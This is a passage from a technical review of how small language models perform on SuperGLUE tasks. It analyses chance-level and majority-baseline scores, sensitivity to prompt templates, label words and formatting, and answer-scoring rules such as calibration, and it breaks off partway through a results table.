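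The Qwen models' good results on RTE weaken an explanation that Brown and colleagues offered for GPT-3's poor results on WiC, RTE and CB. They suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, possibly because it processes text only from left to right. The Qwen models also process text from left to right, so this alone does not prevent a small model from doing well on RTE.

Models of up to a billion parameters with modest training still score much like GPT-3's smallest version. Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, trained eight models of 500 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch. Four were trained only on ordinary text, and the other four also on exercises such as putting shuffled sentences back in order. All eight score clearly above guessing on ReCoRD (60.7 to 65.3,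 against 19.1 for a random choice of name) and above 50 on COPA (61 to 69). They all score below the majority baseline on BoolQ and WSC, and none is distinguishable from guessing on RTE or WiC.

Yamaguchi and colleagues nevertheless interpret some of the differences. In one pair of 500-million-parameter models, the exercises lowered the BoolQ score from 53.1 to 40.6, which they attribute to the model having seen less raw text. Guessing can produce either score, so a shift in label bias would explain the drop just as well. It would also explain the MultiRC gains that they credit to better handling of sentence structure, because the eight models' accuracies run from 45.0 to 53.9, and always giving the same answer scores 42.8 or 57.2, depending on the answer.

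WSC can make a fine-tuning method look better than it is. *AIM-ZO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning methods that save memory by estimating each weight update from the model's outputs alone. Before training, OPT-2.7B scored 36.54 on WSC, or 38 items out of 104. Exactly 38 items are labeled "true", so the model almost certainly answered "true" every time. The paper's own method raised the score to 56.7, which adds 3.4 points to the average over six tasks. Always answering "false" would have scored 63.5. None of the seven methods tested on OPT-2.7B reached that score, and neither did any tested on the 13-billion-parameter version. The best WSC score on the larger model was 61.2, from a method that left it at chance on RTE and WiC.

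As a control, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on examples whose explanations and labels belonged to other items. It scored 62.3 on BoolQ, 21.7 and 48.4 on CB, and 65.1 on WSC. These scores match the test-set majority baselines to one decimal place. With correct labels and explanations, the same model scored 89.2 on BoolQ, 73.8 and 87.2 on CB, and 80.8 on WSC.

### WiC before and after fine-tuning

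WiC is the task on which small models most often score at chance without training. In the zero-shot table by Collado-Montañez and colleagues, 12 of the 16 models with up to about 8 billion parameters are within four points of 50, including Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning raises the score if there are enough labels. *AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest before-and-after figures, covering three small models tested zero-shot, with examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning.

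| Model | Zero-shot | In-context few-shot | Fine-tuned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.8 | 52.3 | 67.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| Pangu-1B | 46.6 | 51.1 | 65.7 | Lin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.5 | 61.5 | 67.8 | Lin and colleagues |
| OPT-2.7B | 54.9 | – | 60.1 | Xie and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.7 | – | 68.2 | Xie and colleagues |

The fine-tuned scores for Qwen3-0.6B and Pangu-1B come from ordinary training. The other three come from memory-saving training, which usually produces lower scores. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary training on the full training set, Llama-3.2-3B scored 68.1 on the test set and Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.8. Their highest WiC score was 76.6, from Qwen3-8B with added explanations, compared with a human estimate of 80.

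Examples in the prompt raised scores by only two to five points, much less than fine-tuning did. The scores of the three models that Lin and colleagues tested spanned 13 points zero-shot but only about two after fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on formal languages, which are artificial languages defined by rules. Models did about equally well after fine-tuning, but their results with examples in the prompt varied widely. A small model's zero-shot or in-context score on WiC is therefore a poor guide to how well it could do after fine-tuning.

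### What a score near chance can mean

A model may score near chance because it lacks the ability the task requires, or because the prompt fails to draw that ability out. A single score isn't enough to tell which, but several of these tables include a second result that helps.

Qwen3-4B's results on CB illustrate the second explanation. Its zero-shot accuracy was 37.5%, well below the baseline of 50.0%. With solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 82.1%, or 46 items right instead of 21. The weights were the same both times, so the zero-shot score badly understated what the model could do. Pangu-1B went from 50.0% to 44.6% on the same task, which fits either explanation.

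On WiC, the Qwen2.5 models that Collado-Montañez and colleagues tested score 62.5 at 3 billion parameters, 58.2 at 7 billion and 51.9 at 14 billion. The template probably suits the 14-billion-parameter model badly, since that model is unlikely to understand word senses less well than the 3-billion-parameter one.

Falcon3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B all score exactly 57.20% on MultiRC. This is the share of candidate answers labeled "false" (2,773 of 4,848), so each model almost certainly gave the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B scores 15.9%, far lower than guessing could produce. A model has to tell right answers from wrong ones to be wrong that consistently. The most likely cause is that the template or the scoring code swapped the two labels, in which case the true accuracy would be 84.1%.

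Collado-Montañez and colleagues do not comment on these MultiRC scores, but the scores affect one of their conclusions. They average MultiRC with four other tasks and find that the average stops improving with model size beyond a certain point. Qwen2.5-7B averages 69.2, below the 74.1 of the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, but reversing Qwen's MultiRC labels would raise its average to 82.9. GPT-3's 0.0% on WiC without examples is also too low to come from guessing.

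WiC provides the strongest evidence that the models lack the ability being tested. GPT-3 scored at chance with every phrasing that Brown and colleagues tried, and ALBERT still scored at chance after training on 32 examples with three templates. Neither result rules out that a better prompt would raise the score. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), which uses newly written items of the same kind, reports that models did better when the prompt listed the word's possible senses.

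The jump after fine-tuning is ambiguous too, because training can teach a model a new ability or bring out one it already has. With PET, 32 examples raised ALBERT's score on RTE from 55.0 to 69.8. That is too few examples to learn textual entailment from, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. On WiC, the same number of examples left ALBERT at 52.4, whereas BERT-Large, a model of about 340 million parameters, reached 69.6 on the test set after training on all 5,428 examples. The model probably does learn something from the WiC labels, perhaps how finely the dataset distinguishes word senses.

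## Experiments that change the wording of the prompt

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a template from the effect of the model by keeping the model and the test items fixed, changing the template or the label words, and comparing the scores. The earliest such experiments on SuperGLUE, from 2020 and 2021, fine-tuned models of a few hundred million parameters on a handful of examples. Later experiments mostly prompt larger models without training them.

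### One item under two templates

Each RTE item consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) quotes the first item in the training set. Its premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." and its hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." The correct label is "not entailment".

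*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reprints the LM Evaluation Harness's default template for this task. The template gives the premise, then "Question:", the hypothesis, "True or False?" and "Answer:". One of Webson and Pavlick's templates follows the premise with "Are we justified in saying that", the hypothesis in quotation marks and a question mark, and uses "yes" and "no" as label words.

A model may be more biased towards the positive label word in one template than in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "True" is on average 1.6 times as probable as "False" under the first template, and "yes" is three times as probable as "no" under the second. Suppose also that this item's content halves both ratios.

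| | "True or False?" | "Are we justified in saying…?" |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, positive to negative word | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Effect of this item | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Ratio for this item | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Probabilities | True 0.16, False 0.20 | yes 0.30, no 0.20 |
| Answer | False (right) | yes (wrong) |

The model gets the same evidence from the item under both templates, but under the second it is too weak to overcome the label bias. An item whose evidence divided the ratio by five would be answered correctly under both, so only the answers to less clear items change. A scoring rule that corrected for the average ratio would give the same answer under both templates, so some of the sensitivity to wording may come from the scoring.

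A template can also change how much an item shifts the ratio. If the second wording made the model give less weight to the word "No", the item might multiply the ratio by 0.9 instead of 0.5. Most of the experiments below report only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish these two effects.

### Templates in few-shot fine-tuning

Schick and Schütze trained the 223-million-parameter ALBERT with PET on 32 examples, using their own templates, the single template that GPT-3 used for each task, or both.

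| Templates | CB (accuracy / macro-F1) | RTE | MultiRC (exact match / F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 85.1 / 59.4 | 69.8 | 37.9 / 77.3 |
| GPT-3's | 83.3 / 58.1 | 71.8 | 25.4 / 68.3 |
| Both | 84.5 / 59.0 | 74.7 | 39.1 / 77.7 |

GPT-3's template did slightly better than Schick and Schütze's own templates on RTE, by about six items, and much worse on MultiRC, by 12.5 points, or roughly 120 questions. Wording may not explain all of the MultiRC gap, because using their own templates for that task, as for BoolQ, means training 18 copies of the model, while using GPT-3's single template means training only three.

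As the last row shows, combining several templates made up for the weak ones on both tasks. This is useful because it is hard to know which template will work without trying it on many labelled items.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) compared four individual templates in *GPT Understands, Too*. They fine-tuned the same kind of ALBERT model on 32 RTE examples, once with each template, and tested each resulting model on the development set.

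| Template | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|
| Does [premise] agree with [hypothesis]? | 57.2 |
| Does [hypothesis] agree with [premise]? | 51.4 |
| Premise: [premise] Hypothesis: [hypothesis] Answer: | 68.6 |
| [premise] question: [hypothesis]. true or false? answer: | 70.2 |

The scores range from just below the majority baseline of 52.7 to 70.2, about the same as PET's. Liu, Zheng and colleagues concluded that performance had no obvious connection with a prompt's meaning, format or grammar. Four templates are too few to show this, and these four arguably suggest the opposite. In the two low-scoring templates, the question is whether the texts agree rather than whether one follows from the other. "It is raining" agrees with "the street is busy" but doesn't entail it.

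They also measured how much scores varied across templates on seven tasks. The standard deviation was 2.7 points on WiC, 3.1 on BoolQ, 3.5 on WSC, 4.3 on CB's accuracy, 5.1 on COPA and 5.3 on RTE. It was 9.2 on CB's macro-F1, which depends heavily on five neutral items. One of the COPA entries in this table looks wrong, because the best template scores 83.3, below the average of 85.3 across all templates.

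Their own method, P-tuning, replaces most of the template's words with vectors that training adjusts. It scored 76.5 on RTE, six points more than the best hand-written template. But P-tuning trained for 3,500 steps, 14 times as many as Schick and Schütze had used for PET, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the template.

### What a template is worth in labelled examples

Another way to measure the effect is to count how many labelled examples a template replaces. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa both with a template and label words and without them, using a newly added layer to output a class number. They trained each version on amounts of data ranging from 10 examples to the full training set, with four runs at each size. The whole study took 1,892 training runs.

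This gives two curves of accuracy against training examples. If the version with a template reaches 70% after 100 examples and the other version needs 380, the template is worth 280 examples at that accuracy. Le Scao and Rush averaged this difference over all the accuracies that both curves reach, which is the same as dividing the area between the curves in that range by the height of the range.

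A second test replaced the label words with random first names, so that the answer to a question might be "John" instead of "yes". The model can learn which name stands for which label only through training, so any remaining benefit of the prompt comes from the template. The test excluded COPA and WSC because their answers are not fixed label words.

| Task | Value of template with normal label words | Value with names as label words |
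|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| COPA | 288 ± 242 | – |
| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 | 309 ± 320 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |
| WSC | 281 ± 137 | – |

On CB, nearly all of the benefit came from meaningful label words. On RTE, the template with names did worse than no template, while on BoolQ it kept more than half of the benefit. WiC is the only exception in the first column, where the version without a template learned faster. This fits the many failed attempts to find a good WiC prompt, so the template format may partly explain a low few-shot score on WiC.

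Le Scao and Rush obtained these values with the best template for each task and the best of the four runs, so a template chosen without knowing which works best would probably be worth less.

When Le Scao and Rush compared the templates with one another, most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The main exception was BoolQ with little training data, where one template was clearly ahead. *GPT Understands, Too* reports a 19-point range on RTE, but the two results may be compatible because Le Scao and Rush reused Schick and Schütze's templates, all of which ask roughly the right question. Choosing among sensible templates may matter little in fine-tuning even if a template that asks the wrong question lowers accuracy substantially. When Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned ALBERT on 32 RTE examples, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across templates and training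 sets, so a gap like that between 68.6 and 70.2 is well within the noise.

### Many templates without training examples

A zero-shot test has no examples to make up for a poor template. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. T0 was an early model made by instruction training, which is further training on many tasks written as natural-language prompts. They started from versions of Google's T5 with 3 and 11 billion parameters and left the five tasks below out of the training.

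They tested each task with every template they had written for it, using rank classification without length correction. RTE had ten templates. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022), which covers the same tasks, lists eight for COPA, ten each for WSC and WiC, and 15 for CB. Each cell below gives the mean accuracy over templates, then the median.

| Task | T5 11B, no instruction training | T0 3B | T0 11B |
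|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 53.0 / 51.8 | 64.6 / 64.1 | 80.8 / 81.2 |
| CB | 34.3 / 33.9 | 45.4 / 50.0 | 70.1 / 78.6 |
| COPA | 54.9 / 55.0 | 72.4 / 74.9 | 90.0 / 90.8 |
| WSC | 54.1 / 57.7 | 65.1 / 64.4 | 61.5 / 64.4 |
| WiC | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.7 / 50.4 | 56.6 / 57.2 |

Sanh and colleagues plot the spread of scores across templates, but the table also gives a lower limit for it, because a mean and a median can never differ by more than one standard deviation. On CB, T0 11B's mean is 8.5 points below its median, so the standard deviation across templates is at least 8.5 points, and some templates must have scored far below 70. For T0 3B, the lower limit on CB is 4.6 points. On the other four tasks, the lower limit is at most three points for both T0 models, so the true spread could be small or large.

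A small spread can also mean that the model does poorly with almost every prompt. T0 3B's median accuracy equals the majority baseline on CB, is one item above it on WSC, and is at chance on WiC. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which Sanh and colleagues ran on the same ten RTE templates, is a clearer case. The template that Brown and colleagues had used scored 58.8, nearly five points below the published 63.5. The other nine scored close to chance, so the median was 53.0 and the middle half of the scores lay within 1.3 points of each other.

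### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

If models used the instruction in a template as a person would, a nonsensical instruction should hurt them. Webson and Pavlick tested this on RTE with more than 30 templates in five groups:

- Sensible instructions, such as asking whether the premise justifies the hypothesis.
- Moderately misleading ones, which ask for a related task, such as whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise.
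- Extremely misleading ones, which ask for an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant text, such as a remark about overboiling bonito flakes in a soup stock.
- No added text, only the premise and hypothesis.

They kept "yes" and "no" as label words throughout, wrote the templates before seeing any results, and trained on four sets of examples. The table shows which groups did significantly worse than the sensible instructions. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets, including most of SuperGLUE but not RTE or CB. GPT-3 was given its examples in the prompt, while the other few-shot models were fine-tuned.

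| Model | Examples | Groups significantly worse than sensible instructions |
|---|---|---|
| T0 3B | 0 | no text |
| T0 11B | 0 | extremely misleading, irrelevant, no text |
| T0++ 11B | 0 | all four |
| ALBERT 235M | 4–256 | moderately misleading, no text |
| T5 770M | 4–256 | none |
| T5 3B | 4–256 | moderately misleading, no text |
| T0 3B | 4–256 | extremely misleading, no text |
| GPT-3 175B | 16 | no text |

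With labelled examples, irrelevant text worked as well as a sensible instruction for every model, including three 11-billion-parameter models not shown here. Misleading instructions hurt some models, but the harmful kind differed between models. ALBERT performed better with the sports question than with the paraphrase question, while T0 performed better with the paraphrase question.

Even T0++, which distinguished all the groups, did surprisingly well with bad instructions. It scored 78% zero-shot when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the sensible instructions. If it had judged grammar, it would have answered "yes" to everything and scored 52.7%. It scored 72% when a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

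Webson and Pavlick concluded that these models don't use instructions in the way people do. They considered two objections. The models might understand the instructions but be unable to do the task, in which case every instruction would give the same poor score. This could explain the near-chance zero-shot results of models without instruction training, but not the few-shot results, which were well above chance. The models might also rely entirely on shortcuts, but this seems unlikely because they did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset designed to detect when models predict entailment from superficial cues.

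The second objection is that models may ignore the added text. Webson and Pavlick replied that all the groups would then have scored the same, whereas templates with no text did far worse. This shows that the text had some effect, but not that the models used its meaning, because even a meaningless sentence separates the premise from the hypothesis and may make the input look more like ordinary prose.

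Equal scores after few-shot training are also weak evidence about whether a model could follow the instruction without examples, because the labelled examples already reveal the task. A person who had seen 32 pairs of sentences with the right answers would probably work out what was wanted and ignore the remark about soup stock. The zero-shot results are the better test, and they are mixed. T0 3B's scores did not differ significantly between sensible and misleading instructions, but T0++'s did. All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, so the experiment can't show how current models behave. It does show that a good score with a sensible template doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction.

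### Label words

Webson and Pavlick also tested 13 sets of label words while keeping the template fixed. The models were much more sensitive to these changes than to changes in the template. With 32 RTE training examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's median accuracy by 22.2 points. Arbitrary pairs, such as "cat" for entailment and "dog" for non-entailment, also slowed learning, and many models using them struggled to reach 60% accuracy even with 64 examples.

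Label words could matter more than the instruction. T0 3B learned much faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" than from a sensible one with "cat" and "dog". A person would presumably find the second combination easier, since they would only have to learn which animal stands for which answer. Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults reached 60% accuracy after 18 trials with an arbitrary code, but those adults were comparing quantities, which is easier than judging entailment.

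The effect of reversed label words shows that the models use what the words mean, but their sensitivity to near-synonyms is harder to justify. Models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", or "good" and "bad", than with "yes" and "no", although these pairs express a similar contrast. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template also often lowered the score. For small fine-tuned models, label words therefore deserve at least as much attention as the question, and a paper that prints its template without them omits an important setting.

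### Punctuation and spacing

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the prompt's words the same and changed only its colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and numbering style. They used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, not SuperGLUE, and kept the solved examples and their order fixed. The models included LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon with 7 billion.

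Researchers drew ten prompt formats at random for each task and measured the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 points, and on a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. In one extreme case, a task of sorting passages into four types of stereotype, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. A model that always gave the same rare label could score as low as 4.3%, so a shift in label bias may account for much of the change.

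Even equally good formats get different scores by chance, so some spread is always expected. The expected range of ten random values is about 3.1 standard deviations. If two formats' errors overlap as much as two models' errors typically do, the scores of ten equally good formats would span about three points on the 1,000 items per task that Sclar and colleagues assumed. Their median spread of 7.5 points is well above that. On SuperGLUE's smaller development sets, the same calculation at 70% accuracy gives about 6 points for RTE and 13 for CB. Two formats used with one model probably share more errors than two models do, so the true figures should be lower, but a ten-point range on CB is still weak evidence that some templates are better than others.

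Most small changes to the prompt had little effect on accuracy. When Sclar and colleagues scored answers with rank classification, a single change, such as a different separator, moved accuracy by at least five points in 11% of cases. The share rose to 24% when they instead checked whether the generated text began with the right answer.

### Small models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on models under 8 billion parameters find effects at least as large, though mostly on other benchmarks. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten instruction-trained models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters on 500 items from each of five benchmarks. None of the five is a SuperGLUE task, but one, MNLI, is similar to CB and RTE. It is a large dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

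Their most striking result came from moving the instruction away from the text to be classified. This lowered the accuracy of five of the models on both single-sentence tasks, by between 6.1 and 47.1 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on AG News, which asks for the topic of a news item, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 92.3% to 48.8% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. The move made almost no difference on two benchmarks of multiple-choice reasoning questions.

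MNLI came out in between, with a clear drop in only two of the five models. It is the best guide to what would happen on SuperGLUE, because every SuperGLUE task also gives the model more than a single sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may fail to distinguish a lone sentence it should classify from one it should continue, but they did not test this. Their reordered prompts for the reasoning benchmarks also differ in wording from the standard ones. If the classification prompts do too, position may not be the only cause of the drops.

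Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of Small Language Models with Blueprints*, found that the better order for the parts of a prompt differs between models. They swapped the task description and the solved examples in prompts for Phi3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On a task that involved judging whether statements about sport are plausible, Phi3-mini and Mistral-7B did better with the description first, while GPT-4o-mini did better with the examples first.

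Han and colleagues' remedy was to search automatically for the best template for each model and task. The search tests every candidate on a few training examples, discards the worse half, and repeats with the rest until one remains. They applied it to prompts that already contained a step-by-step guide written by a larger model. For the two small models, the search raised accuracy in four of six comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.3 points, and lowered it in the other two, by 1.6 and 2.0 points. They attribute the drops to the small number of examples used to compare templates. With 200 to 300 test items per task, changes of this size could also be due to chance.

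Evaluators of instruction-trained models must also choose whether to wrap the prompt in the chat format used in training. *CaLLM* (2026) tested a model from Google's Gemma 3 family with a general-purpose instruction template and with the model's own chat format. On one set of eight tasks, its average score was 0.31 with the template and 0.21 with the chat format. On a second set of 19 tasks, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, because the chat format helped on tasks with fixed answers but hurt on tasks that required free text. SuperGLUE's tasks mostly have fixed answers, so the chat format might well help there, but the results from the first set make this uncertain.

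### Size, instruction training and more examples

Karmakar and Chatterjee's results give little reason to expect that, among small models, the larger ones are more stable across prompts. The table shows the spread in points over four of their prompt variants, leaving out one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. One of the four adds three solved examples, so the spread doesn't come only from changes in wording.

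| Model | Parameters (billions) | MNLI | SST-2 | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 11.0 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 17.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 | 0.8 | 39.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 9.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 25.4 | 45.6 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7.0 | 53.8 | 91.6 | 56.8 |
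| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 21.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

Across the five benchmarks, the rank correlation between model size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 and was never significant. With ten models, a correlation would need to reach about 0.65 for significance, so these tests could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Comparing models from the same family doesn't reveal one either. On MNLI, the two Llama models have the same spread, while the larger model has a wider spread in the Gemma family and a narrower one in the Qwen family.

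SmolLM2's spread of 0.8 on MNLI could mean either that the model is steady across prompts or that it guesses with every prompt. DeepSeek-R1-7B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed only 32 tokens for an answer in these variants. Its huge spreads probably come more from cut-off answers than from misunderstood prompts.

Larger models were still sensitive to prompt format in 2023. Sclar and colleagues tried 320 formats on LLaMA-2-70B, with one solved example in the prompt, and found a median spread of 17.1 points. This figure is not directly comparable with the 7.5 points above, because trying more formats produces more extreme results.

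Instruction training helps more clearly, but the benefit depends on how varied the templates are. Sanh and colleagues compared versions of T0 trained with one template per dataset and with an average of 5.7. The second version had a higher median on eight of 11 test datasets and a narrower spread on seven. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 was less effective, raising the median on all five datasets they checked but narrowing the spread on only one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that robustness grows with the number of templates, in experiments that include Qwen3-8B. Ordinary instruction training does not guarantee robustness, since Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads in Falcon-7B-Instruct.

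More solved examples in the prompt did not reliably reduce the spread. In Sclar and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2-70B, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29.2 points with one example and at least 31.0 with five. Fine-tuning on more examples reduces the effect of label words, because training can teach the model what any word stands for, but this takes more data than a few-shot test provides. In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, the gap between the pair "yes"/"no" and similar pairs closed only at 256 examples, eight times as many as FewGLUE has for each task.

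## Experiments that change how an answer is read off the model

Experimenters commonly use several rules to turn a model's output into an answer, and these rules can give different answers from the same probabilities. Some of the rules are meant to remove label bias, which may cause part of the sensitivity to wording described above.

### The scoring rules

An answer can be several tokens long. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt x and on the tokens before it, so the log-probability of an answer y with n tokens is a sum:

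log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Rank classification can compare these totals directly or adjust them first. It picks the answer with the highest value of one of the following:

- Total log-probability: log P(y | x).
- Log-probability per token: log P(y | x) / n.
- Neutral-prompt correction: log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₀), where x₀ is a short text without the item, such as "because" or "answer:".
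- Calibration on an empty input: P(y | x) / P(y | x₁), where x₁ is the full prompt, including any solved examples, with "N/A" or nothing in place of the item.

The per-token rule corrects for the total's bias toward short answers. The last two rules do the same calculation, since subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities. They differ only in the prompt used to compute the divisor. Both measure how much the item itself raised the probability of an answer.

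Here is an example with invented numbers. Answer A has four tokens and answer B has seven.

| | A | B | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −9.2 | −12.6 | A |
| Per token | −2.3 | −1.8 | B |
| Log-probability after the neutral prompt | −10.0 | −12.9 | – |
| Total minus neutral | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |

Answer A is about 2.2 times as probable after the item as after the neutral prompt, while answer B is only 1.3 times as probable. The per-token rule picks B because B's words are easy to predict even without the item.

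Calibration can reverse an answer in the same way. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 on an item, but 0.7 and 0.3 on an empty input. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 0.86 for "yes" and 1.33 for "no", so the answer changes to "no". With two labels, this raises the probability needed for a "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7.

Generation scoring also comes in several forms. The experimenter can require the model's text to match the right answer exactly, measure their word overlap, or use a second language model to judge whether the text is correct.

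Brown and colleagues used the per-token rule for most multiple-choice tasks and beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, for free text. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) note in *Surface Form Competition* that GPT-3's published results use a neutral-prompt correction on only three datasets, none of them in SuperGLUE.

When the label words are single tokens, as "yes" and "no" usually are, the total and per-token rules pick the same answer. In SuperGLUE, the choice of rule therefore matters mainly for COPA, whose answers are clauses, and ReCoRD, whose answers are names.

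### Correcting for a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues argue that the total underrates answers that have many paraphrases. If someone wants to submerge himself in water, "whirlpool bath" may be the only sensible option on the list, but a model will give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. They call this surface form competition. In their COPA example, the model must choose whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, but when they divided each answer's probability by its probability after the word "because" alone, "it was 3 AM" scored higher.

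They tested the rules zero-shot on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy on the four SuperGLUE tasks they included. The "item ignored" column gives the accuracy from picking the most probable answer after the neutral prompt alone.

| Task | GPT-3 size | Item ignored | Total | Per token | Neutral-prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2.7B | 54.8 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| | 6.7B | 56.4 | 75.8 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
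| | 13B | 56.6 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 84.2 |
| | 175B | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.7B | 62.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| | 6.7B | 37.8 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| | 13B | 62.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| | 175B | 37.8 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| RTE | 2.7B | 47.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 51.6 |
| | 6.7B | 52.7 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 48.7 |
| | 13B | 52.7 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 54.9 |
| | 175B | 47.3 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 64.3 |
| CB | 2.7B | 8.9 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 57.1 |
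| | 6.7B | 8.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 39.3 |
| | 13B | 8.9 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| | 175B | 8.9 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 50.0 |

The correction clearly helps on COPA. With it, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scores 74.4, slightly more than the 6.7-billion-parameter model scores with the per-token rule, and the 13-billion-parameter model slightly outscores the largest model in the same comparison. Changing the scoring rule can therefore raise accuracy as much as a large increase in model size. The COPA scores move in steps of 0.2 points, so they must come from 500 items, presumably SuperGLUE's training and development items together, which makes them fairly precise. The gains were smaller for GPT-2, whose four sizes run from 125 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Compared with the total, the correction changed their scores by between −0.4 and +3.0 points.

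Results are mixed on the tasks with fixed label words. Scores on CB changed by at most three items. On RTE, the correction raised the largest model's score by 8.3 points and lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's by 6.5. A rule that ignores the item always gives the same answer, so the "item ignored" score on each of these tasks is the share of items with that label. On CB that answer was "neutral", which is right for five of the 56 items. On BoolQ, always answering "yes" beat every other rule for the 2.7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that BoolQ's questions were too hard for these models.

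Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that surface form competition explains the gain on COPA. They reversed each item so that the model scored the same text, "the bar closed", after each of the two possible causes. With only one text to score, no paraphrase can take probability from one option and not the other, and all the scoring rules give the same answer. They report that scoring by total probability does better on the reversed items, as their explanation predicts. But in their table it improves for only four of the eight models. Average accuracy rises from 71.9 to 72.7, while the neutral-prompt correction on the original items averages 74.8. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide part of a real gain, but the experiment is weak support for the explanation. The correction may work on COPA for some other reason, such as removing a preference for common phrases.

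### Calibrating on an empty input

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) presents a correction for the bias towards particular labels that solved examples in a prompt can cause. In a film-review prompt with one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the review was just "N/A". The method averages the label probabilities from three inputs without content ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string), then divides the label probabilities for each real input by those averages. It needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

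These experiments used CB and RTE with five random sets of training examples and a fixed template. The table gives the mean accuracy and, for prompts with examples, the standard deviation across the five sets.

| Task, examples in prompt | 2.7B plain | 2.7B calibrated | 175B plain | 175B calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB, 0 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 48.2 |
| CB, 1 | 33.8 ± 16.6 | 33.0 ± 7.3 | 50.9 ± 6.7 | 51.8 ± 7.2 |
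| CB, 4 | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 54.2 ± 4.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
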